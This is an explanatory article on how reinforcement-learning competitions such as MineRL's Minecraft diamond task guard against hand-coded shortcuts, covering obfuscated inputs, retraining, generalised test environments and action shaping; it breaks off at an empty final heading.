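# Stopping hard-coded shortcuts in reinforcement-learning benchmarks: obfuscated actions and observations, and domain randomisation

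## Agents, environments and the Minecraft diamond task

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Researchers compare these methods on benchmarks, which are often video games or other simulations with a fixed scoring rule. The score is supposed to measure how well a method learns, but an entrant who knows the game can write that knowledge into the program, and a high score then partly reflects the person's understanding of the game. Benchmark designers have tried to prevent this by hiding the meaning of the program's inputs and controls, changing the look and rules of the game between development and testing, and forbidding some kinds of hand-written preparation. The MineRL competitions, held from 2019 to 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, combined all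 three measures. They asked entrants to train a program that finds a diamond in the video game Minecraft.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is the simulated world it acts in. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward and the next observation. An episode is one run from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network.

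The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which *Learning to Play* (2026) defines as a tuple of five parts, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states the environment can be in and $A$ the set of actions open to the agent. $P$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R$ gives the reward for doing so. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to an assumption about $P$: the next state depends only on the present state and action, so earlier history adds nothing. The aim, in the undiscounted form that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives, is a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected sum of rewards from the starting state $s_0$:

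$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Discounting greatly reduces the weight of distant rewards in long games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) uses $\gamma = 0.997$ for an agent that plays Minecraft at twenty steps a second, so a reward fifty seconds in the future counts for about 5% of its undiscounted value.

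Minecraft also breaks the assumption that the agent sees the whole state, since a player cannot see behind a hill or under the ground. For such cases, *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) adds two parts to the tuple: a set of possible observations, and a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The policy then maps observations to probabilities over actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the agent may need some memory of what it saw earlier.

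A policy maps observations to actions. A learning algorithm produces a policy, either from the agent's own experience or from recordings of someone else's. The same algorithm produces quite different policies in Minecraft and on a simulated robot arm. A benchmark that tests a submitted policy therefore measures how well one network plays one game. It reveals much less about the algorithm, because the tester cannot see how much computing power, tuning or hand-written help went into the network. To evaluate the algorithm, someone other than the entrant has to run it.

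Imitation learning is the main alternative to learning from reward. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network is trained to predict a human player's next action from what the player saw. At test time, the agent takes the actions the network predicts. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on a Minecraft task where the agent could chop up to 64 logs. Behavioural cloning averaged 43.9 logs, with a very wide spread between episodes. DQN, a standard algorithm that learns from reward, averaged 3.7, about the same as an agent acting at random. But DQN scored 55.6 and behavioural cloning 5.6 on a navigation task that gave a little reward for every step towards the goal. So demonstrations help most where reward is rare, as it very much is in the diamond task.

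### The diamond task

In the ObtainDiamond task, each episode starts the agent at a random spot in a newly generated Minecraft world with an empty inventory. The agent acts twenty times a second, and the episode ends when it finds a diamond, dies, or reaches 18,000 steps, which is fifteen minutes of play.

MineRL's *General Information* specifies the agent's observations and actions. The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels from the player's point of view, a count for each of eighteen kinds of item (logs, planks, sticks, coal, iron ore and so on), and the type and wear of the item in its hand. At each step it sets eight on-off controls, such as forward, jump and attack, and two camera angles. It can also craft, smelt, place or equip an item by name. Together these choices form a single action, with about 1.7 million possible combinations before counting the camera angles. Crafting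 is easier for the agent than for a human player, because it can choose "craft planks" in a single step instead of opening a crafting menu and dragging items around.

Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron, and so on back to collecting wood from a tree. The agent earns a reward the first time it obtains each item in this chain in an episode.

| Item | How the agent gets it | Reward | Running total |
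|---|---|---|---|
| Log | chops a tree | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | crafts | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | crafts | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | crafts | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | crafts near a crafting table | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | mines | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | crafts near a crafting table | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | crafts near a crafting table | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | mines | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | smelts near a furnace | 128 | 291 |
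| Iron pickaxe | crafts near a crafting table | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | mines | 1024 | 1571 |

An entry's score is its average total reward over many episodes. An agent that makes a wooden pickaxe every time and never gets further scores 19. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, explain that the organisers made the rewards climb steeply to favour agents that come close to a diamond over agents that reliably collect the early items. This makes scores somewhat sensitive to luck, because the reward for one diamond adds about five points to an average over 200 episodes.

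Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019), in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, considered finding a diamond by random exploration practically impossible because the chain is long and the ore is rare. Experienced human players need 20 minutes on average, or 24,000 actions, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). That is longer than a competition episode.

Agents have since learned to obtain diamonds under looser conditions. Hafner and colleagues trained an algorithm called Dreamer on a single GPU for nine days, with no human recordings, and all of their agents found diamonds within 100 million steps. They allowed thirty minutes per episode and more than twelve times the experience that the competition permitted. They also changed how blocks break, because breaking a block normally requires holding a key down, which is hard for a policy that samples a new action at every step.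 The task remains in use as one of Tang and colleagues' seven test environments.

### One if-then rule

Some steps in ObtainDiamond are trivial to program and others are very hard. Kanervisto and colleagues observe that crafting means picking a specific action once certain requirements are met, which "a single if-then statement" can handle. To make a wooden pickaxe, for example, the agent has to craft a table, place it, look towards it and issue the right crafting action. A programmer who knows the recipe can write a few lines of code that check the inventory for enough planks and sticks, then place the table and craft the pickaxe.

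A learner has to discover the same sequence from a reward it receives at most once per episode, and the competition allows only enough experience for about 450 full-length episodes. Kanervisto and colleagues give the rarity of the reward as one reason why success rates dropped sharply at the wooden pickaxe for entries that had to learn everything, but not for the best entry that could use hand-written code.

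Chopping a tree, by contrast, can't be done with a short rule. The observation doesn't include the nearest tree's position, so the agent has to recognise a tree in a small image, in a landscape that varies between episodes, and then steer towards it. Learning has worked better than hand-written rules for this.

Suppose an entrant trains a network only to chop trees and writes the crafting rules by hand. When both parts work, the agent scores 19, the same as an agent that learned the whole sequence. Only one of the first agent's points comes directly from learning, and the other eighteen come from the script. Across the whole chain, crafting and smelting account for 466 of the 547 points available before the diamond. These figures somewhat overstate the script's contribution, since it scores nothing until the learned part has collected some wood. Because of that dependence, nobody can divide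 the final score between the programmer and the learning.

Whether this matters depends on what the benchmark is for. In *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, their report on the 2020 competition, Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) accept that a working solution in robotics or self-driving is useful however it was developed. A program that finds diamonds in a video game has little use in itself, so most of the value of such a contest lies in the algorithms it produces.

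### The 2020 protocol

The organisers' answer was to score the training procedure itself. They first did this in 2019, and the 2020 edition ran as follows.

1. Every team received the same recordings of human play, more than 60 million frames, or over 800 hours at twenty frames a second. The recordings covered ObtainDiamond and six related tasks, such as chopping trees and making an iron pickaxe. Each frame pairs what the player saw and held with the keys and mouse movements that followed.
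2. On top of the recordings, an agent could spend 8 million frames in the environment during training, about 111 hours of play. Skipped frames counted too. Training had to fit on one NVIDIA P100 graphics processor in four days. A second track allowed no practice in the environment at all, only the recordings.
3. In Round 1 the teams trained their own agents within these limits and submitted the trained agents. The organisers ran them in worlds that the teams had not seen and averaged the score over 200 episodes. Every team with a score above zero went through.
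4. In Round 2 the teams submitted only their training code. The organisers ran it from scratch on the fixed hardware, in an altered version of Minecraft with different textures, different action effects and different game dynamics. They then scored the resulting agents in the same way.

The training budget was small by the field's standards. Guss and colleagues note that well-known algorithms needed between 44 million and more than 200 million frames to reach human level on Atari games, which are far simpler than Minecraft. The organisers chose hardware at the upper end of what a consumer might own, to reduce the advantage of teams with large computing clusters.

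Round 2 also depended on the organisers having stored the data that passed between each human player's computer and the game server, which let them replay old sessions with new textures and lighting. Without this, an algorithm that learns by imitation would have trained on images that looked different from the game it then played.

Retraining works well against help that is not in the code. If a team has trained for longer than the rules allow, the extra training is lost when the organisers retrain from scratch. To stop teams from smuggling in a trained network, the rules called for deleting large files from each submission and running the code without internet access. They deliberately let teams start from a publicly available pretrained network, provided that nobody had trained it on Minecraft data.

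A hand-written rule, such as one that crafts a pickaxe when the inventory holds enough planks, survives retraining on the organisers' machines because it is part of the training code or of the agent that the code builds. In the first round in 2019, the only defence was to read the submissions. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, report that a committee spent more hours than expected looking for manually specified policies, whereas limits on frames and training time were easy to enforce because they are numbers. The altered environment of the final round gave some further protection, but a rule about planks still works with new textures as long as the program can tell which number counts planks and which action crafts a pickaxe. For 2020 the organisers therefore replaced the readable inventory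 and action labels with vectors of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.

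## What counts as a shortcut and what counts as legitimate knowledge

Nobody can build a learning agent without knowing something about its task. The designer chooses a type of network, a learning rate and a way of exploring, usually because those choices worked in earlier trials. A ban on all prior knowledge would disqualify every entry, so a benchmark needs a way to separate acceptable knowledge from knowledge that makes the score misleading.

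In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues draw the line between shortcuts and legitimate knowledge according to what the test score is meant to predict. Researchers use a test game to gauge how a method would perform across a wider range of conditions, which the paper calls the target distribution. An algorithm overfits the evaluation if it does well in the test but not across the target distribution.

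### Environment overfitting

The best-known kind of overfitting is data overfitting, in which a program trained on a fixed set of labelled examples learns their quirks and then fails on new examples from the same source. Researchers guard against this by keeping some examples back for testing. Data overfitting is usually a smaller worry in reinforcement learning, because a simulator can supply fresh experience for every test.

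Environment overfitting occurs when the learning algorithm itself is so closely customised to the test environment that it performs poorly in other environments the designer meant it for. Emanuel Falkenauer called this "method overfitting" in 1998. Whiteson and colleagues consider it a particular danger in reinforcement learning because designers can run the simulator as often as they like. A designer can try one learning rate or state representation after another and learn more about the coming test from each run. By the time of the official evaluation, the agent may have little left to learn.

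Mountain Car, a standard test problem, provides the extreme case. A car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to build up speed, and it loses a point at every time step until it reaches the top. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) imagine a "learning algorithm" that follows the best policy, which researchers have long known, from the first episode and never changes it. No real learner could beat it, since a learner has to spend some episodes finding a good policy. Yet the program learns nothing and would fail in almost any other environment.

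Whiteson and colleagues assume a designer who cares only about the score, because a test that holds up against such a person will hold up against anyone. But they believe most bias is unintentional. Someone who has worked on Mountain Car for years, for example, brings that experience to every design decision. When their next algorithm scores higher, nobody can be sure whether the algorithm is better or the designer just knows the problem better.

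The 2011 paper distinguishes fitting, which is customising an algorithm to the target distribution at the expense of environments outside it, from overfitting, which is customising it to the evaluation at the expense of the target distribution. On this account, fitting is always good and overfitting is always bad. The same code can be either, depending on the target distribution. For example, a hand-written rule for crafting a pickaxe is fitting if the designer only wants an agent for Minecraft, but overfitting if the designer wants an algorithm for any game with a long chain of intermediate goals.

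A target distribution normally contains more than one environment. If it contained only one and the designer knew its rules, a planning method could compute a good policy and there would be nothing to learn. This is true even if the environment includes chance events, because someone who already knows the odds of a die can't predict the next throw any better by seeing more throws.

### Shortcuts that people write and shortcuts that networks learn

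The designer of the Mountain Car program wrote the shortcut into it, but a network can also learn a shortcut during training. For example, an agent trained on the Atari game Pong may follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, which works until the opponent behaves differently.

A learned shortcut of this kind fits neither of the categories above. It isn't data overfitting, because the cue keeps working on any amount of new experience from the same game. It doesn't have to involve environment overfitting either, since the same algorithm might produce a good policy if trained in the changed game.

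A safeguard can therefore stop hand-written shortcuts without stopping learned ones. If the organisers hide which number in the observation counts planks, a person can no longer write a rule about planks. But a network trains without that label, so it can still learn to use any cue that happens to predict reward.

Retraining also misses some shortcuts. *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions* (Houghton, 2020) proposes retraining each submission on a held-out test set, which penalises code that depends on details of the original environment. But an algorithm prone to learned shortcuts can still pass, because it learns new cues in the new environment. Zero-shot transfer, where a trained policy faces a changed environment without further training, exposes those cues. But a policy written entirely by hand may easily pass a zero-shot test if the programmer anticipated the change.

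### Testing on a distribution of environments

Whiteson and colleagues' remedy is aimed at the designer's knowledge. They replace the single test environment with a generalised environment

$$G = \langle \Theta, \mu \rangle,$$

where $\Theta$ is a set of environments and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over them. For each trial the evaluator draws a new environment $\theta$ from $\Theta$ according to $\mu$, and the agent has to learn in it without knowing which one it has received. If $S_x$ is the score of agent $x$ in a trial, the simplest overall measure is the expected score across the distribution:

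$$\mathbb{E}[S_x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[S_x \mid \theta]\,\big].$$

One example is a simulated helicopter that has to hover in place while the wind differs from trial to trial. However much designers practise, they can't know the wind in the next trial. Varying the wind limits every designer's knowledge to the same degree, which makes comparisons fairer. But designers can still hard-code whatever stays the same throughout $\Theta$, such as the force of gravity, without penalty.

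In the open version of the method, the designer knows $G$ and can draw any number of practice environments from it. Other researchers can run the same test years later, so the field can track its progress. But $G$ may only approximate the target distribution. The organisers of a helicopter test may have only a rough idea of typical winds, and an agent tailored to their guess could crash in real weather. Whiteson and colleagues call this problem "uncertainty overfitting".

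The secret version protects against that as well. The designer receives a fixed set of tuning environments, and the evaluator tests the agent on other draws from the hidden $G$. The organisers don't need a formula for $G$ as long as they can produce sample environments, but they do need a trusted third party to run the test. To compare agents from different periods, they would also have to keep $G$ secret for years, so the method suits one-off events such as competitions.

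A third version is meant to give the same protection without secrecy. The evaluator defines a meta-generalised environment $H = \langle \Gamma, \tau \rangle$, where each element of $\Gamma$ is a whole generalised environment and $\tau$ is a distribution over them. In each meta-trial, the evaluator draws one $G_i$ and runs the agent in a series of environments from it. An agent that meets several strong winds in a row can infer that this $G_i$ is windy and prepare for the next trial. Merging all the generalised environments into one distribution would lose this relationship between the environments in a meta-trial. However, Whiteson and colleagues say the number of trials required could be prohibitive.

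The MineRL contest of 2020 comes closest to the secret version. Its organisers retrained each submission on a "re-rendered, private dataset and domain", according to the official rules page, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020* (2020). Teams could submit code every two weeks during that round, received a score each time, and kept their best result. Repeated scores gradually reveal information about a hidden test, although a few scores reveal much less than a simulator would.

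### An experiment with a deliberate cheater

Whiteson and colleagues tested their method on a learner that normally needs prior knowledge of the range of each state variable. The learner uses tile coding, which lays several overlapping grids over the variables' possible values and learns a weight for each cell. If the range is much too wide, most observed values fall into a few cells and the learner can't tell them apart.

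In ordinary Mountain Car the designer just looks up the range. A learner that works out the range by itself has no advantage there, however useful that ability might be elsewhere. To make the ability matter, Whiteson and colleagues built generalised versions of three standard problems: Mountain Car; Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm; and Puddle World, where it crosses a plane while avoiding puddles. Each environment differed from the standard problem in three respects:

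- A random perturbation altered the effect of every action. Its size lay between $-N$ and $N$, with $N$ drawn from 0 to 0.5 for each environment.
- Randomly chosen functions scaled, shifted, inverted or bent the observations. The agent lost no information, because the functions were reversible, but the range of the numbers varied dramatically between environments.
- Episodes began either from a fixed state or from a random one, with equal probability.

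Like the MineRL organisers' later embedding, the observation functions give the agent equivalent numbers in an unfamiliar form.

Three families of agents took part. The adaptive agents started without knowing the ranges. When they observed a value outside their current grid, they stretched the grid and carried the learned weights over to the matching cells. The fixed-range agents used the smallest range that covered every environment in the experiment. The third family, which the paper calls the "cheater" approach, received the exact range for each environment.

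Each family had 3,024 possible configurations, combining 7 learning rates, 9 values of a parameter that spreads credit back to earlier steps, and 48 grid layouts. Every configuration ran for 70,000 time steps in each of 25 tuning environments, for a total of about 5.3 billion tuning steps per family on each of the three problems. The best configuration from each family then ran once in each of 100 new environments.

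The adaptive agents beat the fixed-range agents on all three problems (significant at the 5% level) and roughly matched the cheaters. Tuning couldn't make the fixed-range agents competitive, because a range wide enough for every environment was far too wide for most of them. The gap between the fixed-range agents and the cheaters also indicates how much knowing the range in advance helps. An ordinary benchmark gives every designer that knowledge, so the gap never appears in the scores.

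Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the distribution to favour the adaptive agents. The experiment is good evidence that a varied test can reveal a benefit that does not show up in a single environment, but it provides little evidence of how useful the adaptive method is in practice. It also cannot establish whether success across $G$ carries over to environments outside $G$, because the tuning and test environments came from the same distribution.

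The same experiment also showed a flaw in averaging scores. When Whiteson and colleagues pooled the three problems into one distribution, the average depended on the arbitrary scale of each problem's rewards. They therefore also estimated $P(S_x > S_y)$, the probability that agent $x$ outscores agent $y$ in the same environment, which doesn't depend on that scale. By that measure, the adaptive configuration with the best average was significantly worse than the one that won the most pairwise comparisons.

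### The early competitions

The reinforcement-learning competitions held between 2005 and 2014 tested these ideas in practice. Before them, according to *A Standard Benchmarking System for Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2006), researchers often had to report results on environments designed for their own algorithms. White's solution, which the competitions used, was RL-Glue, a protocol that lets any agent program exchange actions, observations and rewards with any environment program.

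At first, the organisers relied on testing agents in several domains. In *The First Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition*, White announced a pentathlon for the event that ended in December 2006, to be won by the agent with the best performance across all five domains. This makes it harder to win with a trick that suits one problem, but a designer who knows all five can still prepare for each.

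The organisers went further in 2008, when they fundamentally redesigned the competition to encourage robust learning methods and first developed generalised environments (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010, *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition*). ICML's workshop programme, *Second Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* (2008), lists six events: Mountain Car, Tetris, helicopter hovering, a ball-keeping game, a real-time strategy game and a polyathlon. Entrants in the polyathlon didn't know in advance which tasks their agents would face, so they could build in general assumptions about the tasks but had no particular task to write rules for.

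The organisers kept the code that generated the test environments private until the competition was over. When Tanner (2008) released it in *First Dump of the Secret Code*, he explained that the official practice runs in Tetris had used ten environments and the final test ten others. The competition restricted what designers knew about the test but, unlike the later MineRL, did not restrict their resources. There was no limit on computing power, and an entrant could use "a supercomputer or a laptop".

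The winning helicopter entry shows what a designer can do within such rules. The organisers released ten sample environments with different winds and tested the agents in fifteen others. Before the competition, the winning team evolved a specialised controller for each sample. In every test environment, the agent flew one episode with each controller and then used the best for the remaining 990. It never crashed, and its rivals all did at least a hundred times worse. By the 2011 definition this is a legitimate fit to the distribution, and the agent did adapt to each new wind. But nearly all the learning had happened beforehand, and during the test the agent only had to choose among ten finished policies.

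For 2009 the organisers made the wind change during flight, and in the team's own trials the old method crashed in about one run in ten. The team replaced it with a more elaborate method, which did best in 19 of 20 test runs, crashed in the other, and finished second. A method can thus do very well on one distribution and become unreliable on a much more complex version of the same task.

Another safeguard comes from automated planning, where programs work out sequences of actions from a description of a problem. *The first learning track of the international planning competition* (Fern, Khardon and Tadepalli, 2011) describes a 2008 contest in which entrants could not change their code or adjust its parameters once they knew the test domains. The organisers could then reveal the domains openly, because entrants could no longer use that knowledge in designing their programs.

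### Where MineRL drew the line

The MineRL organisers combined an altered test environment with a written list of permitted and prohibited techniques. AIcrowd's rules require a submission to train its model "without relying on human domain knowledge". Nobody could comply with that literally, so what is allowed depends mainly on the examples that follow it. The last two columns below show the results of applying two possible tests to those examples.

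| Technique | Ruling | Refers to something specific in Minecraft? | Usable unchanged in other games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states ("curiosity") | Allowed | No | Yes |
| Extra reward for approaching tree-like objects | Prohibited | Yes | No |
| Learned controller that chooses between sub-policies | Allowed | No | Yes |
| Hand-set switch between policies when the agent holds a certain item | Prohibited | Yes | No |
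| Acting on every second time step, using the last two observations | Allowed | No | Yes |
| A single added action for "walk forward for 2 seconds" | Prohibited | Yes | Only if the game has a forward control |
| Rescaling observations using their past average and spread | Allowed | No | Yes |
| Hand-written edge detector applied to the image | Prohibited | No | Yes, if the game provides images |

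Most of the rulings follow from one requirement in Guss and colleagues' report on the 2020 contest, that the code must make "no semantic reference to the environment". A curiosity reward meets this requirement because it only measures how unfamiliar an observation is, whereas a tree bonus depends on the designer knowing that trees matter. The same requirement explains the two rulings on timing. Acting on every second step treats all actions alike, so the designer doesn't need to know what any of them does, but "Walk forward for 2 seconds" picks out one action by its meaning and repeats it forty times.

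An edge detector finds sharp changes in brightness in any image, yet the rules give it as an example of Minecraft-specific processing. Teams could use pretrained networks, including ones trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The first layers of such networks typically contain edge filters, so a team could use edge detection that a network had learned from photographs, but not edge detection that a person had written. In this case the ruling depends on where the knowledge came from and little on its content.

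Some knowledge of Minecraft also gets past both tests. Repeating actions is more useful in Minecraft than in many other games because many tasks require the same action many times in a row, so a team that knows this has a reason to try longer repeats. Curiosity makes more sense in a game where new places and items lead to reward than in one where novelty is mostly a distraction. Guss and colleagues concede that knowledge of the game's mechanics shows up in the structure of the entries, such as the choice of hierarchical methods.

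The team HelloWorld, which came second in the final round, split each episode into stages based on the reward collected so far and trained a separate policy for each stage. That reward roughly indicates which items the agent has already obtained. A hand-coded switch that read the inventory would have broken the rules. HelloWorld followed them by training another policy to switch between the stage policies, though much the same information guided the design.

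The organisers' stated aim gives the list a more principled basis than the examples do. Guss and colleagues wanted algorithms that generalise across domains and tasks, including ones with different states and actions. By that standard, a tree bonus is a clear case of overfitting, a curiosity reward is not, and the ban on edge detectors looks like a mistake or a precaution. But the contest was narrower than this aim. It tested every entry in some version of Minecraft, with the same chain of items from log to diamond. The test would therefore have rewarded knowledge of that chain, so the written rules had to exclude it.

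The line between a shortcut and legitimate knowledge depends on what a reviewer can see in the code. A reviewer can find a condition that depends on the number of logs, but can't tell whether a team chose a hierarchical method for general reasons or because its members play Minecraft. Guss and colleagues suggest that a future contest could also train each submission in a different domain. A bonus for trees would then not help in a game without trees, and the organisers would depend less on reading code.

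### The case for specialisation

Some researchers doubt that generality is worth pursuing. Terran Lane and William Smart argued in 2005 that the standard formal models of reinforcement learning are "so general as to be nearly useless in many cases of practical interest". They recommended dividing the field into sub-disciplines, each exploiting the structure of an important special case.

The No Free Lunch theorems lend this some mathematical support. Roughly, they state that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem is weighted equally, so an algorithm can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. Whiteson and colleagues note that where the theorems apply, customising an algorithm to a particular setting may be the only option.

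They reply that specialisation is compatible with protection against overfitting. A researcher who cares only about helicopters can choose a target distribution of helicopters, and exploiting the physics of flight then counts as fitting rather than overfitting. In the 2009 paper, Whiteson and colleagues suggest that researchers could begin with highly specific classes of tasks and broaden them gradually. Hardly anyone wants an algorithm for every logically possible environment, so the theorems are also less of an obstacle than they seem.

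This answers Lane and Smart, but it makes every verdict depend on the choice of target, which people can dispute. An entrant who hard-codes the pickaxe recipe can say that Minecraft was the target all along, and nothing in the definition of overfitting rules that out. To settle the matter, the organisers have to state the target in advance and should preferably test on environments drawn from it. Even if the target is Minecraft alone, an agent has to find trees and ore in a world it has never seen. But the recipes are the same in every world, so an agent has to learn them only if the organisers change them or keep the designer from using them.

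## Action shaping and feature engineering, and how much they are worth

A designer can build knowledge of a game into an agent without changing the learning algorithm. Action shaping alters the list of actions the agent chooses from, and feature engineering alters the inputs it receives. Both are routine in video-game research, and most of the techniques depend on readable labels. A designer who can see that one command crafts a pickaxe and another crafts a torch can keep the first and delete the second. The MineRL organisers hid the labels to prevent this.

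### Ways of reshaping the actions

In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki surveyed how researchers and competition entrants had changed the actions in Minecraft, Doom, StarCraft II and other games, and found three common changes.

The simplest form of action shaping is to remove actions. Minecraft players can sneak, but sneaking does little to help anyone find a diamond, so entrants often removed it. They often removed walking backwards too, because an agent still acting at random wastes time stepping back and forth. Another form is to keep an action permanently on. Several teams in the 2019 MineRL competition made their agents attack at every step, which helped them learn to gather resources.

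Designers also discretise continuous controls. MineRL's camera accepts any angle, and entrants usually replaced it with a few fixed turns. Smaller turns let the agent aim more precisely but take more steps. *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues, 2020) used turns of 22.5 degrees, so a quarter turn takes four steps. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) used turns of two degrees, so a quarter turn takes 45.

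The third change is flattening. A player can press several keys at once, and a network can decide on each key separately. Flattening replaces these decisions with one choice from a list of the permitted combinations. Some algorithms need such a list, including the usual form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of every entry and picks the highest. Each extra on-off key doubles the list, so designers usually delete most of the combinations.

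A macro-action combines many steps into a single action. In the 2021 MineRL competition, team X3 wrote one that kept attacking until the inventory changed or time ran out, and another that cleared a nearby vein of ore. The policy then has to make one right decision instead of dozens in a row.

Masking removes an action only while it is useless. For example, a designer can set the probability of crafting a pickaxe to zero until the agent holds the materials. This keeps the agent from wasting time on failed attempts, but it requires the designer to know the recipe already.

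### From 8.6 million combinations to twenty

MineRL's eight on-off controls have $2^8 = 256$ combinations. The game also has five item commands: place (7 options), equip (8), craft (5), craft near a table (8) and smelt (3), counting "do nothing" as an option for each. These multiply the total by 6,720. A designer may want a short, flat list of actions for the diamond task instead.

| Step | Combinations left |
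|---|---|
| Limit the camera to five choices: still, up, down, left, right | 256 × 6,720 × 5 = 8,601,600 |
| Allow only one item command at a time, and never together with movement | 1,280 + 26 = 1,306 |
| Delete item commands that a diamond doesn't require, such as those for axes and torches | 1,280 + 13 = 1,293 |
| Keep seven of the movement and camera combinations | 7 + 13 = 20 |

The seven actions are walking forward, walking forward while jumping, attacking, and turning the camera in four directions. The thirteen item commands craft planks, sticks, a crafting table, a furnace and three pickaxes; smelt iron; place the table and the furnace; and equip each pickaxe.

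The number of combinations removed is a poor measure of how much knowledge the designer has added. Of the 8,601,580 combinations removed, all but 1,286 went in the second step, which takes hardly any knowledge of Minecraft. The third step removes only thirteen but helps the agent far more, because every item command that remains belongs to the chain that leads to a diamond. The number removed is also a poor guide to how hard the game is to learn, because a network that decides on each control separately needs only 52 outputs to cover all 8.6 million combinations.

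According to the survey, the winning team in 2019 used a list of 10 actions and the runner-up used 216. The runners-up, Amiranashvili and colleagues, later used 130 in an improved version of their entry. They removed sneaking, ruled out contradictory pairs such as forward and backward, and allowed at most three movement controls at once. If a combination contained more, they discarded the extra ones in a fixed order, with sprinting first and forward last. They also made the agent jump constantly unless it was attacking.

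This much shaping still didn't make the task learnable from reward alone. With the same 130 actions, Rainbow, an algorithm that used no human recordings, beat random behaviour only at chopping trees. Even there, it earned no reward in one of three training runs.

### Reshaping the observations

Frame stacking gives the agent several recent images at once, because a single image doesn't show which way things are moving. Team WinOrGoHome, which won the unrestricted track of the 2021 competition, took every fourth observation and stacked the latest four of these. Each 64 × 64 image has three colour channels, so the network received 64 × 64 × 12 numbers covering about 0.6 seconds of play.

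Adding past frames can also make an agent worse. Kanervisto and colleagues found this in their work on behavioural cloning, as other researchers had with imitation. They also note that past frames can conflict with action shaping. If the designer has deleted "backward" from the recordings, a sequence of frames can show a player moving backwards with no matching key press in the data.

WinOrGoHome also gave the agent a cumulative count of each item it had collected during the episode. The agent can use this count to work out whether it has already earned the one-off reward for planks, which it can't tell from its current inventory once crafting has used them all up.

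Amiranashvili and colleagues gave the network each count as a row of ones and zeros, so a count of 3 became a row with three ones. The row for planks was long enough to count to 64, but the row for logs only to three, so the format reflected which quantities matter in the game.

A colour mask marks every pixel whose colour falls within a range chosen by hand. A mask for lava, for example, would mark bright orange pixels. X3 used masks to recognise certain blocks and avoid dying, so the network did not have to learn to recognise those blocks.

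Obfuscation blocks only some of these techniques. It rules out hand-written cumulative counts, because the designer can't tell which numbers in the inventory vector count planks. Frame stacking still works, because it treats all inputs alike. Colour masks also work, because the agent still receives an ordinary image. The organisers needed the altered textures and the written rules to stop colour masks.

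### Experiments on action shaping

Competition entrants mostly chose their actions by intuition. Kanervisto and colleagues tested action shaping in 2020 by training agents with different versions of the actions in five environments and comparing how fast and how well the agents learned. They used PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from reward, except in StarCraft II, where they used a similar method that scales better to many machines.

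| Environment | Removing actions | Discretising | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get-To-Goal, a simple navigation task | Faster learning | Usually faster learning | Slower learning when there were many actions |
| Six Atari games | No clear effect overall | Not tested | No clear effect overall |
| Doom, three scenarios | Worse results in the harder scenarios | Essential in all but the easiest scenario | No clear effect if the agent could press several buttons at once |
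| Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game | Faster learning without "backward" | Not tested | No clear effect |
| StarCraft II, four small tasks | Better on two tasks, no gain on two | Not tested | Not tested |

Removing actions helped in some games and hurt in others. In Obstacle Tower, every agent that could walk backwards learned more slowly than those that couldn't, which fits the idea that opposite movements cancel out during random exploration. In Doom, the smallest set of buttons (move forward, turn left and attack) was enough to complete the tasks, but agents with more buttons did better in the harder scenarios. Oddly, in the Atari game Enduro, agents with all eighteen joystick actions beat those with only the nine that the game uses, although the other nine have no new effects.

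Discretising actions helped more consistently, but part of the benefit may come from the software. In the navigation task, continuous control was the slowest to learn with one library of algorithms, but faster than some of the discrete versions with another.

Masking helped most where few actions were possible at any moment. In the StarCraft II task of building a base and training soldiers, agents needed it to learn at all. It also helped considerably in a resource-gathering task, but made no difference in a simple navigation task and a battle. Further limiting the agents to the actions each task requires improved results again in the first two tasks and left the others unchanged.

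Kanervisto and colleagues advise designers to start with only the necessary actions, discretise the continuous ones, avoid flattening, and restore the others once the agent can learn. They didn't run their experiments in Minecraft, and some of the comparisons rest on only three training runs. But the differences between games are large enough to matter for benchmark design, since a ban on action shaping could make one game almost unlearnable and have no effect in another.

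### The value of a crafting script

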